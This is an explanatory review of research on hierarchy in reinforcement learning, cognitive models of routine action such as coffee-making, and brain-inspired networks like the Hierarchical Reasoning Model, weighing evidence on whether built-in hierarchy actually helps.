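Options also have drawbacks. A door-opening skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. More importantly, someone or something has to find the options. According to Klissarov and colleagues, a common pitfall is that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the problem with a flat agent. If discovery takes 10,000 attempts and the options then save 500 attempts per task, the agent has to learn 20 tasks to make up for the attempts used in discovery. Discovery would be easier if a pretrained model already contained such structure, so some researchers look for it there.

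Training two levels at once creates a further problem, because each level learns while the other is changing. A controller may try "grind the beans" early on, when the grinding policy is still poor, and learn to avoid that option. The grinding policy then gets no more practice. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving each option its own reward, so that grinding can improve whatever the controller does next.

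### Why learned options collapse

Ideally, an agent would learn its options from the task's reward alone. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced an influential method for this, called option-critic. In the four-rooms grid, the option-critic agent learned about as fast as flat agents and recovered faster when the goal moved.

Options learned this way often collapse. Some shrink to a single step, while in other cases one option never stops and takes over the whole task. Either way, the result is equivalent to a flat agent, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025).

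If an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, a flat policy can in principle earn as much reward as any hierarchy, so the agent earns no extra reward by keeping its options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) uses this to explain why options trained to maximise reward tend to shrink and disappear.

Option-critic's training rule shows how it happens. The rule compares the current option with the best one available:

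A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)

When A is negative, training makes the current option more likely to stop. Suppose "grind" is worth 6.9 and "pour" is worth 7. For "grind", A is 6.9 − 7 = −0.1, so "grind" becomes more likely to stop. If the estimate for "grind" later rises to 7.1, its A is zero, so training doesn't make it less likely to stop again, and "pour" now becomes more likely to stop. Because A is never positive, ordinary fluctuations in the estimates push every option towards stopping at every step. Liu and Jing (2026) proved in *When Do Options Help?* that if the agent uses the same values to choose options and to stop them, this training approaches a rule that stops every option after one step.

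One remedy is a deliberation cost, a margin by which another option must be better to justify switching. With a margin of 0.5, the −0.1 for "grind" becomes +0.4, and training makes the robot more likely to keep grinding. But someone has to choose the margin, and if it is too large, the options may never stop.

One option takes over for a different reason. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), the stopping rule tends to suppress whichever option looks worse, even if the agent hasn't explored it properly yet. An option that happens to do well early can therefore dominate.

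Henaff and colleagues avoid learning a stopping rule by having their controller choose both an option and how long to run it, from a list of lengths that double each time. Running an option once for eight steps earns about the same reward as running it twice for four steps each. A training bonus for varied choices also discourages the controller from always picking the shortest length, and they saw no such collapse.

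### How much of the benefit was exploration?

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the possible benefits of hierarchy. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. In their best hierarchical agent, the upper policy set a target location every ten steps and the lower policy moved the robot's joints to reach it. In 10 million training steps, hierarchical agents did well while flat agents made almost no progress.

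The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one, which drew 30 percent of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that its updates added up rewards over several steps. Those multi-step rewards had not been enough to help a flat agent that had only its own experience. This suggests that hierarchy helped mainly by improving the experience the agent collected, rather than by making it easier to learn from that experience.

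They also tested two simpler ways of exploring. One agent switched at random between a policy that sought reward and a policy that headed for random locations. Another switched at random among five reward-seeking policies. Each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, and on every task at least one of them matched it. Keeping the same policy for several steps usually worked better than switching at every step.

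This is good evidence that these tasks didn't need a learned controller. It's weaker evidence that they didn't need anything like a hierarchy, because both alternatives kept several policies and committed to one for a while, which a strictly flat agent doesn't do. The researchers also gave the hierarchical agent a convenient kind of subgoal, positions on the floor, and didn't test transfer.

### Larger and fairer comparisons

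Earlier hierarchical agents mostly trained on millions of steps, while flat agents often trained on billions. Henaff and colleagues built a hierarchical system that ran at 86 percent of a flat agent's speed and added only about 3 percent to the network's parameters. They used it to train agents for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful run often takes 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Each agent had two lower-level policies, called options. One earned reward for increasing the game score and the other for increasing the character's health.

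A hierarchical agent with these extra rewards has more information than a flat agent trained on the score alone, so the researchers varied the rewards and the hierarchy separately:

| Agent | Score reward only | Score and health rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Baseline | About the same |
| Hierarchical | About the same | Clearly higher score |

Neither the hierarchy nor the extra reward helped without the other. A flat agent that always gets a reward for health tends to avoid fights, whereas a controller can wait to pursue health until the character needs it. The comparison is strong evidence that hierarchy is useful, because the flat agent had the same rewards and the researchers searched for the best way to weight them.

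The advantage of hierarchy depends on the task. In simulated mazes, flat agents solved every existing layout once they had enough training. The researchers then designed a G-shaped maze in which the agent has to move away from the goal before approaching it. Their hierarchical agent succeeded about 70 percent of the time, and the others never did. Its options also relied on human knowledge of what to reward. In two smaller games, an agent that learned its own option rewards took longer to do about as well.

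Matthews and colleagues took this further by letting the controller mix five rewards in different proportions. Over the course of 40 billion steps, their agent outperformed flat agents and the system from Henaff and colleagues. It learned more slowly at first and pulled ahead only after about 5 billion steps, although people often expect hierarchy to help most when experience is scarce.

They also varied how far ahead the controller looked. A discount factor of γ gives an agent a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps and 0.9995 to about 2,000. Changing the controller's horizon made little difference, and a hierarchical agent whose controller had a discount factor near 0.99 still beat a flat agent at 0.9995. Matthews and colleagues concluded that hierarchy helped through exploration rather than long-term reasoning. They may be right, but the test is indirect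 because the lower-level policy kept a horizon of about 1,000 steps throughout, and they didn't use a shadow agent to check whether better experience explained the gain.

Hierarchy also helps agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings without exploring, so exploration can't be its only benefit. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour. None solved all four test tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Making one method's network up to 35 times larger didn't fix the problem.

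The researchers blame the length of the tasks. Many methods base each value estimate on the next one, so errors build up along the chain. In a puzzle where the agent had to learn a long series of correct moves, updates that spanned 64 steps held up better than one-step updates as the series grew. Such updates don't require a hierarchy, but the researchers' best method overall also used subgoals to break up the policy's task, in addition to shortening the chain of value estimates.

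A flat agent can sometimes benefit from subgoals during training and then act without them. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) first trained a policy to reach nearby goals. They then trained a single flat policy to reach distant goals by imitating the actions the first policy would take toward useful subgoals along the way.

Zhou and Kao compared their flat policy with HIQL, a leading hierarchical method, on 20 datasets. The flat policy had the higher average success rate on 14 and was never more than three percentage points behind on the others. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for HIQL. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the HIQL results came from an earlier benchmark study and Zhou and Kao adjusted their own method's settings for one task. It still shows that an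 agent can match a good hierarchical method without using a hierarchy when it acts.

Liu and Jing give the clearest example of a benefit wrongly credited to hierarchy. Adding options to option-critic improves its performance on the four-rooms task, but not because the actions last longer. Adding options helped just as much when Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after one step.

The problem was that the policy inside each option settled on the first action that looked good and almost never tried another. In one version of the task, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59 percent of squares, however many options the agent had. But extra options served as backups, so the share of squares where every option was stuck fell from 59 percent with one option to 4 percent with eight.

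Liu and Jing then made the agent take a random action on 10 percent of steps during the second half of training. They turned this exploration off again for the test:

| Number of options | Average steps to goal, original training | Average steps to goal, with added exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

With the added exploration, one option was enough, and it did better in all 350 training runs. The study covers one algorithm on small navigation tasks and doesn't test transfer, so it can't explain the NetHack results. Its broader lesson is that researchers should fix the simple agent before crediting the hierarchy, including in language-model systems where one model directs others.

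### Do people learn with subgoals?

Henaff and colleagues' agents needed good subgoals, which people seem to find without much help. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) develops a mathematical account of which hierarchy is best for a given set of tasks. Roughly, the best hierarchy is the one that allows the shortest description of how to do all the tasks.

Suppose one doorway connects two rooms of ten squares each. An agent that stores a separate route from every square in the first room to every square in the second needs 100 routes. If it uses the doorway as a subgoal, it needs only 20, ten to the doorway and ten from it. Using a corner as the subgoal would barely reduce the number because few routes pass through it.

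People's choices fitted this account in four behavioural experiments. In one, people learned how a set of locations connected, then chose where to put a bus stop. They favoured the bottlenecks between clusters. This is evidence that people find good subgoals, but it doesn't show how the brain learns to reach them.

Habits also suggest hierarchy. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, used a task with two decisions in a row. If people select a habit as a single sequence, then someone who makes the first choice out of habit should make the second out of habit too. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that the evidence favours this view over one in which habits are separate responses. A fixed sequence is simpler than most options, though, because an option's policy can react to what happens along the way.

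In 2009, Matthew Botvinick, Yael Niv and Andrew Barto proposed how the brain might use options. In their account, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds the current option, which changes which actions the striatum favours, much as a goal biases competing pathways in Miller and Cohen's theory. The orbitofrontal cortex helps track values that depend on the option. In *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2017), Rasmussen, Voelker and Eliasmith built the main components of such a system from simulated neurons and found that the hierarchy improved its performance, so the scheme could work in something like a brain.

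The proposal also makes a prediction that experimenters can test. To learn an option, the brain would need an internal reward for reaching the subgoal, known as a pseudo-reward, and a signal for unexpected progress or setbacks along the way:

subgoal prediction error = pseudo-reward + γV(new state) − V(old state)

V here is the value of a state for reaching the subgoal, not for completing the whole task.

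José Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues looked for this signal in 2011 with a video game in which people drove a truck to a package and delivered it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place. Suppose it starts 200 units from the truck and 400 from the house, and jumps to a point 300 from each. The whole journey is still 600 units, so the expected reward for the delivery hasn't changed, but the subgoal of reaching the package is now further away. A hierarchical learner should therefore have a negative prediction error, while a flat learner should have none.

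One EEG experiment and two fMRI experiments found responses consistent with a subgoal prediction error, including in the anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers compared these jumps with others that left both distances unchanged, so the response wasn't just surprise at seeing the package move. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014) argue in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* that people may also use hierarchy to plan.

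The truck experiments are good evidence that the brain tracks progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the final goal. They are less informative about learning, because people already knew how to make the deliveries and the experiments did not test whether this tracking improved their driving.

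## Can hierarchical behaviour arise without a built-in hierarchy?

Everyday tasks such as making coffee have steps within steps. In the 2000s, psychologists used rival models of the same task to argue over whether the system that produces such behaviour must have levels too. AI researchers have since looked inside trained networks for levels that were not built in. A single network can learn to behave hierarchically, and it can represent subgoals without being given labels for them. It is less clear when it can use those subgoals to solve a new problem.

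### Two models of making coffee

In 2000, Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a model of coffee-making with an explicit hierarchy of schemas. A schema is a stored unit of knowledge about how to do something, such as adding sugar. "Make coffee" sits at the top, and simple actions such as picking up a spoon are at the bottom. The model works roughly like this:

1. An active schema sends activation down to the schemas that serve its goals.
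2. Schemas on the same level inhibit one another, so that one of them usually wins.
3. Goals act as gates. A step receives activation only when the steps that have to come before it are complete.
4. The model suppresses a simple action as soon as it has happened, but a higher schema stays active until its goals are met.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, objected that this design assumes much of what it should explain. It doesn't explain how people learn the hierarchy or what mechanism detects when a step is complete. They also described a waiter with three regular customers: one takes no sugar, one takes one spoonful and one takes two. If the waiter has one schema for adding sugar, the amount can't vary. If he has a separate schema for each customer, the model leaves out nearly everything the routines have in common.

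Their alternative was a recurrent network with no schemas. At each step, its input described the object at the focus of attention and the object in hand. The input fed 50 hidden units, which also received their own activity from the previous step. The output was one of 19 actions, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". They trained the network to predict the next correct action in four versions of making coffee and two of making tea. They also trained it on 267 single-step examples of what is physically possible, such as putting something down only while holding it.

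After the network had gone through this material 20,000 times, Botvinick and Plaut ran it 300 times without correcting it, and it made no errors. On some runs, the first input included an instruction to make coffee or tea, but later inputs did not.

The hardest point comes just after the network stirs in the sugar, when its input in both tasks is a cup of brown liquid and a spoon in hand. It should put down the spoon and drink if it is making tea, but look for the carton if it is making coffee and hasn't yet added cream. The input is the same in both cases, so the hidden units have to carry the difference. Botvinick and Plaut plotted the activity of those units and found that the patterns for adding sugar to tea and to coffee followed paths of nearly the same shape, slightly shifted from each other. A version trained on the waiter's three orders also made no errors, and it used very similar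 patterns for the steps the orders shared.

The network therefore held information about goals that cover many actions and last for many steps. It had two of the three kinds of hierarchy defined earlier, abstraction and a range of timescales. It lacked the third, asymmetric influence between levels, because the same 50 units represented both the whole task and the current step.

### The slips each model makes

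William James described absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another, and end up in bed. Both models reproduce this kind of mistake, as a good model of routine action should.

Cooper and Shallice made their model omit steps by weakening the influence of higher schemas on lower ones, and repeat steps by weakening the inhibition between schemas. Botvinick and Plaut produced both kinds of slip with one change, adding random noise to their network's hidden units. With mild noise, the network's errors were mostly whole subtasks carried out correctly at the wrong time. It left out the sugar, added it twice, or put cream in the tea.

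A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the hidden units represent "making tea" as 0 and "making coffee" as 1, and the network adds cream whenever the value is above 0.5. Noise that pushes a tea-making run from 0 to 0.6 puts cream in the tea. If coffee is much more common in training, the cut-off might fall to 0.3, and less noise would cause the same mistake. In the actual simulations, the odds of this mistake were 0.02 when training included five times as much tea as coffee, 0.07 with equal amounts, and 0.15 with five times as much coffee as tea. People also tend to slip from a rarer task into a more common one.

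The network also makes a less obvious prediction, that an interruption in the middle of a subtask should cause more slips than one near the end. Halfway through adding cream, the next action is the same whether or not the sugar is already in, and the network's patterns for "sugar added" and "sugar not added" are closer together than at either end of the subtask. A disturbance at that point can easily turn one pattern into the other, but the mistake appears only when the network has to choose the next subtask. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed the prediction in people who made coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions. This is some of the best evidence for the network, because the result would be hard to guess just from knowing that coffee-making has subtasks.

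With stronger noise, the network's behaviour broke into fragments, much like that of patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who have trouble with everyday sequences after brain damage. As errors became more frequent, a growing share of them were omissions, as in patients. The model from 2000 had failed to reproduce this pattern. The match is loose, though. At one noise level, omissions made up 77 percent of the network's errors, compared with 30 to 40 percent in most patient studies.

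### The exchange of 2006

In their reply, *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006), Cooper and Shallice compared the two models, ran further simulations, and concluded that an adequate account of flexible behaviour needs explicit schemas and goals that cause actions. Botvinick and Plaut see a schema, at least in routine behaviour, as only an observer's description of what the network does.

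Flexibility is a reasonable requirement. A person who finds the coffee already sugared skips that step, because the goal is sweet coffee and the movements are only a way to get it. Botvinick and Plaut's network learned from examples of every sequence it later produced, so its 300 perfect runs show that it could keep track of its place in a familiar routine, but not that it could put together a new one.

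Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique mistook superficial features of their implementation for fundamental problems with the theory. That is a reasonable defence of recurrent networks in general, because a network with 50 units and six training sequences can't show what a larger one would do with more varied experience. But for the same reason, it couldn't show that a larger network with more varied experience would be flexible.

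Later work mostly kept the recurrent network and tried to add what it lacked. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* identifies two shortcomings of the 2004 model: it learns in an implausible way and does not account for goal-directed behaviour. The paper proposes learning from reward as a remedy for both. In *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009) built a recurrent network that learns and connects to a system for deliberate control. In two experiments reported in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people readily adapted routine procedures when circumstances changed, and their choices depended on more than which steps usually occur together.

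The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. A well-practised routine doesn't need a separate unit for each level, but changing the routine to suit a new situation probably needs some representation of the goal, whether designers supply it or training produces it. Botvinick later co-authored the 2009 proposal that the prefrontal cortex holds options, though that proposal concerns learning and choice more than habit.

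### Control mechanisms that training produced

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues showed that a recurrent network can even acquire its own way of learning. They trained it on families of related tasks, using a dopamine-like signal to adjust its connections slowly. At each step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward as part of its input. They then fixed the connections, and the network still learned new tasks from the same family because its internal state kept track of which actions had been rewarded.

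One test came from Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1940s. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and got several tries before a new pair replaced them. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After many pairs, they needed only one try, because even a wrong first guess revealed where the food was. The trained network behaved in the same way.

This fast learning arose from slow training without being explicitly programmed, so the two processes form a hierarchy of a kind, with the slow one producing the fast one. But the researchers had chosen a recurrent network, given it its rewards as input and trained it on tasks with a common structure. The result shows that these conditions can be enough for fast learning to arise in a small network. It provides little evidence about the layout of the prefrontal cortex, because the model represented that region and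 its connections to the basal ganglia and thalamus as one undivided network.

Transformers have no recurrent state or built-in gates for working memory. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (2024), Aaron Traylor, Jack Merullo, Michael Frank and Ellie Pavlick nevertheless found something like gates in a small transformer. They trained the network on a task modelled on those used to study gating in people. It had to store some symbols in numbered slots, ignore others, and report whether a symbol matched the one in a given slot.

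In a transformer, each item in the sequence has a key, and each position that needs information has a query. The position draws mostly on items whose keys match its query. Suppose the sequence is "store A in slot 1", "ignore B in slot 1", "store C in slot 2", followed by a question about slot 1. To answer correctly, the network must retrieve A and ignore B. Traylor and colleagues found that training had led the keys to reflect whether an item should be stored, as an input gate would, and the queries to select which stored item to use, as an output gate would.

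The transformer kept B in the sequence, but training made later positions unlikely to draw on it. The gates worked side by side, like those in O'Reilly and Frank's model, with no higher gate controlling a lower one. The study weakens the case that a machine needs a purpose-built gate for working memory, but it tested a very small network on a task that could hardly be done without gating.

### When do separate pathways form?

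Each of the networks above was a single module, whereas a brain has many regions of different sizes and kinds. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) found that such a mixture doesn't sort itself into specialised pathways by default.

The network had three layers, each with three "experts": a recurrent network with 32 units, another with 16, and a shortcut that passed the signal through unchanged. A router in each layer set the weight of each expert at each moment. The researchers trained the network on 82 short cognitive tasks, such as comparing two stimuli after a delay.

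They measured how much computation a task used by multiplying each expert's weight by the square of its size and adding the results. If a layer gives 10 percent of the weight to the large expert, 30 percent to the small one and 60 percent to the shortcut, the total is 0.1 × 1,024 + 0.3 × 256 + 0, or about 179. If real pathways had formed, separately trained copies should have used similar amounts of computation for the same task, but in the basic version the average correlation between copies was only 0.03.

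The researchers then added three constraints:

- A cost for using larger experts raised the correlation to 0.15.
- Reducing that cost on tasks the system was still bad at raised it to 0.71. Without this adjustment, the system can save on computation by sending a task to small experts before it has learned to do it.
- Randomly switching off experts with little weight during training made the pathways self-sufficient. In the basic version, removing every expert that contributed less than 2.5 percent cut accuracy from 98 percent to 16 percent. With the random switching, accuracy fell only from about 86 percent to the mid-to-high 70s.

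The third constraint lowered accuracy from 98 percent to 86 percent, which means about seven times as many errors. Cook and colleagues describe this effect as relatively minor, but it is a large loss of accuracy to accept for a tidy internal structure.

With all three constraints, harder tasks used more computation. Disabling the large experts impaired performance on difficult tasks but had little effect on the easiest ones, similar to the effect of damage to the multiple-demand network in people. Difficult tasks also moved to more complex pathways early in training and then gradually shifted to simpler ones, as some skills seem to do in the brain.

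The cost term made some of these similarities likely, since it rewards the system for using as little machinery as each task allows. The pathways also don't form a control hierarchy, because signals pass through the layers in one direction and the only component that directs others is the router, which the designers built in.

There may also be reasons to keep abstract and concrete information separate. In *Requirements of abstract tasks explain hierarchical structure in prefrontal cortex*, Tukker, Haselager and colleagues used a recurrent network in which an upper cluster of units sent signals to a lower one but received none back. In one version, abstract information entered only the upper cluster and concrete information only the lower. In the other, both clusters received both kinds of information.

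Separating the information helped when the network had to remember something over many trials, or when one cue determined which half of a large set of other cues mattered. It hurt when the memory was short or the cues were few, because the network then mainly had to combine information. However, when Tukker and colleagues changed the strength of the connections from the upper cluster to the lower one, the same version could perform better on every variant of the task. Both versions had the same one-way wiring, so the experiment shows when it helps to separate information between levels, but not whether levels would appear in a network built without them.

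### Finding subgoals and using them

The 2004 coffee network never had to put familiar steps together in a new order. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned only to predict actions could do this.

The tasks required an agent to visit coloured squares in a particular order. In one version the agent moved around a seven-by-seven grid, and in the other it controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The agent received a reward only for completing the whole sequence, and stepping on the wrong colour ended the attempt.

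In the grid, a subgoal was a fixed pair of colours, and each training task consisted of three subgoals. The test task had six, and none of its five transitions from one subgoal to the next had occurred in training. The robot trained on sequences of three colours, and its test used four, again with only new transitions. An agent that had only memorised routines would fail these tests.

The study had five steps.

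The researchers trained a base network to predict actions from recordings of skilled agents, using a transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the robot. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or indication of what the agent was trying to reach.

They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the transformer's internal activity. Its accuracy rose from about 30 percent in the early layers to about 50 percent in the middle layers, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing among the four subgoals. Some error is expected because the subgoal is often impossible to tell at first, since the same first few moves might lead to red or to green. The classifier gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent got further.

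**Steering with labels.** For each subgoal, the researchers trained a small controller that changed the activity in the middle of the network:

new activity = e + Ue

Here e is a list of 256 numbers describing the network's current activity, and U is a table of numbers that determines how to adjust them. Switching on the right controllers in the right order let the base network complete the new, longer tasks at a high rate without retraining. Changing the activity changed where the agent went, so the activity didn't only correlate with subgoals. But at this stage the researchers supplied the subgoal labels and the order.

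**Discovering subgoals without labels.** A second network, the metacontroller, learned to generate the controllers itself. It holds a short code, z, that determines the current controller, and updates it like this:

new z = β × proposed z + (1 − β) × old z

When β is near 0, the old code stays, and when β is near 1, the proposed one replaces it. The input gate in O'Reilly and Frank's model controls updates to a stripe in much the same way. During this training, the part that proposes codes received a summary of the whole recording, including what happened later, because an agent's destination is often clear only in hindsight. A penalty limited how much of this information that part could pass on.

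After training, β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the subgoal changed. Nobody had labelled those moments or directly rewarded the metacontroller for switching rarely. The codes did not always work as commands, though. In one check with the robot, imposing the code for a colour partway through a run raised the chance of reaching that colour only from 23 to 36 percent.

**Learning from reward.** In the final step, a policy that uses only past activity replaces the part that had access to the future. This policy is the only part that learns from reward. It chooses a code, the base network acts until β signals a switch, and the policy then chooses again.

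An idealised calculation shows how much this could help. If the policy picked among the four grid subgoals at random and the network carried out each one perfectly, it would complete the correct sequence of six once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts on average. A million attempts would give it about 240 successes to learn from. The pretrained network acting one step at a time succeeded about once in a million attempts, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

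The researchers ran each method 30 times on each test task:

| What learned from reward | Result over a million attempts |
|---|---|
| The pretrained network, one action at a time | Failed to learn |
| CompILE, an earlier method that also finds subgoals in recordings | Stayed close to zero |
| A metacontroller forced to choose a new code at every step | Did fairly well at first but failed to improve |
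| A metacontroller trained together with the base network | Stayed close to zero |
| A metacontroller added to a frozen base network | Reached a high success rate |

For the robot, the researchers measured success relative to the skilled agent that supplied the recordings, which itself completed only 70 percent of the test tasks.

The third row helps separate the benefit of choosing among codes from the benefit of holding each code until the subgoal changes. Choosing among codes gave that system a good start, but it still couldn't identify which of its many choices had led to the reward. Holding each code left far fewer choices to consider.

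### Why freezing the base network mattered

When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the base network and the metacontroller together, most settings produced a single switch at the start, and one code covered the whole task. Learned options can collapse similarly when one option takes over. The researchers argue that pretraining had already organised the base network's activity around subgoals. If that network stays fixed, a little information about each new subgoal greatly improves its predictions, so the metacontroller learns to supply that information at the right moment. If the base network can also change, training can improve the predictions in other ways, and the network loses its organisation around subgoals.

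The robot experiment is the cleaner test of this because the jointly trained system started from the same pretrained network, and the difference was whether that network could change. In the grid experiment, the jointly trained system started from random connections, so it also lacked the pretraining.

In the study, an ordinary network that had learned only to predict what comes next developed representations of subgoals. Using them to solve a new task from rare rewards required an added controller, which acts on the base network, works with whole subgoals and holds each one for many steps. The combined system is hierarchical in all three senses, but its designers built in part of that hierarchy.

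These results don't show that flat networks can't use what they represent. The tasks were built from subgoals, the recordings came from agents that pursued those subgoals competently, and each environment had only one test sequence. The network that learned one action at a time also had no special help with exploring, though such help was enough for a flat agent to match a hierarchical one in some of Nachum and colleagues' experiments. Kobayashi and colleagues themselves cite studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, in which recurrent networks with no added metacontroller, trained only by reinforcement learning, developed planning routines that unfold over several steps.

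## Did a two-level network modelled on the brain owe its results to the hierarchy?

Kobayashi and colleagues added a slow controller to a network that had already learned from recordings. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025, has a slow level and a fast level from the start. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say the design was inspired by how slower, higher areas of the brain guide faster, lower ones. HRM did very well on hard puzzles for its size, but later experiments suggest that most of this performance came from training the network to keep improving its own answer. The evidence that two levels help is stronger for language models, although the best of it comes from HRM's own developers.

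### Two states at two speeds

HRM has two modules, each a small transformer with its own state. The fast module updates its state L at every step. The slow module updates its state H only once every T steps. If x is the puzzle, the two rules are:

Lᵢ = f_L(Lᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ₋₁, x)

Hᵢ = f_H(Hᵢ₋₁, Lᵢ) if i is a multiple of T; otherwise Hᵢ = Hᵢ₋₁

Training shapes the functions f_L and f_H. The fast module computes each new state from its own last state, the slow module's current state and the puzzle. The slow module gets information about the puzzle only through the fast module's state. The network produces its answer from the slow module's final state.

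Suppose, just for illustration, that each state is a single number, both start at 0, and the puzzle is the number 16. At each step, the fast state moves halfway towards the sum of the slow state and the puzzle. After every third step, the slow state moves halfway towards the fast state. Two slow cycles look like this:

| Step | Fast state | Change in fast state | Slow state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
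| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 2.25 | 7 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

In the first cycle, the fast state is settling, and its next change would have been only 1. The slow update gives it a new target, so it moves by 4.5 instead. Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical convergence. They argue that ordinary recurrent networks settle too early, so further steps change almost nothing, and that the slow updates keep HRM computing for longer. In the real network, each state has 512 numbers for every square of the grid, and the version for ARC puzzles takes two fast steps per cycle.

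Two cycles make up one round, which ends with a complete draft answer. HRM can then run another round from the states it has reached, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Training corrects the network after every round, without tracing errors back through earlier rounds. The network therefore learns to improve the previous round's draft.

HRM also learns when to stop. After each round, it estimates the value of halting and the value of continuing. Halting is worth 1 if the draft is exactly right and 0 otherwise. HRM stops when the estimate for halting is higher. For example, it runs another round if the estimates are 0.6 for halting and 0.8 for continuing, but stops if they are 0.85 and 0.8. The expected value of control includes a penalty for effort, but this comparison does not.

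### The original results

ARC-AGI-1 tests whether a system can infer a rule from a few examples. Each task has two or three pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM, which has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 tasks, scored 40.3 percent. Two much larger language models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, scored 34.5 and 21.2 percent.

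The language models are a poor control for the hierarchy because they differ from HRM in almost every way. A better control is an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data. It scored less than half as much as HRM on ARC-AGI-1 and, with 1,000 training examples, failed completely on hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes. But it produced its answer in a single pass, while HRM has two levels and also refines its answer repeatedly, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two differences helped.

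### Taking the network apart

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, investigated HRM in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives HRM's score on 100 hidden tasks as 32 percent, down from about 41 percent on the public ones. The drop is fairly large, but the hidden tasks may be harder, and a network that had only overfitted the public tasks would probably have scored 10 percent or less. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version that requires more steps of reasoning and uses rules that depend on context, HRM scored 2 percent.

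The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public tasks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with a transformer of equal size, keeping the refinement | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one refinement instead of none | Gain of 13 points |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with up to 16 rounds, but answer after one | More than 15 points better than training with one |
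| Train only on examples from the tasks in the test | Score falls from 41 to 31 percent |

The most surprising result, in the fourth row, is that much of the benefit of refinement remains even when the network doesn't refine its answer at test time. Training the network to refine its answers must therefore also improve its first answer.

The first row counts heavily against the hierarchy, though the comparison matched parameters but not computation. HRM did more computation than the transformer, which could explain part of its lead. The researchers also hadn't tuned the transformer's settings. But extra computation inside HRM didn't necessarily help, since both increasing and decreasing the number of fast and slow steps made it worse. The two designs did equally well with one round. HRM led with more rounds, but its lead narrowed as the number grew.

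The last row bears on how general HRM's ability is. HRM trains on the worked examples from the tasks it will be tested on, in up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions, but never on the hidden answers. It kept most of its score when ARC Prize removed all the other tasks from training, so it was mostly learning a separate solution for each task, with limited help from what it had learned on others.

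### Removing a module, or a state

*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more direct test. The slow module was removed and the fast one was doubled from four layers to eight, so the total number of layers stayed the same. This single-module network performed about as well as the original.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network. It keeps a draft answer in one state and its intermediate reasoning in another, updates the reasoning six times, and then updates the draft. With 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

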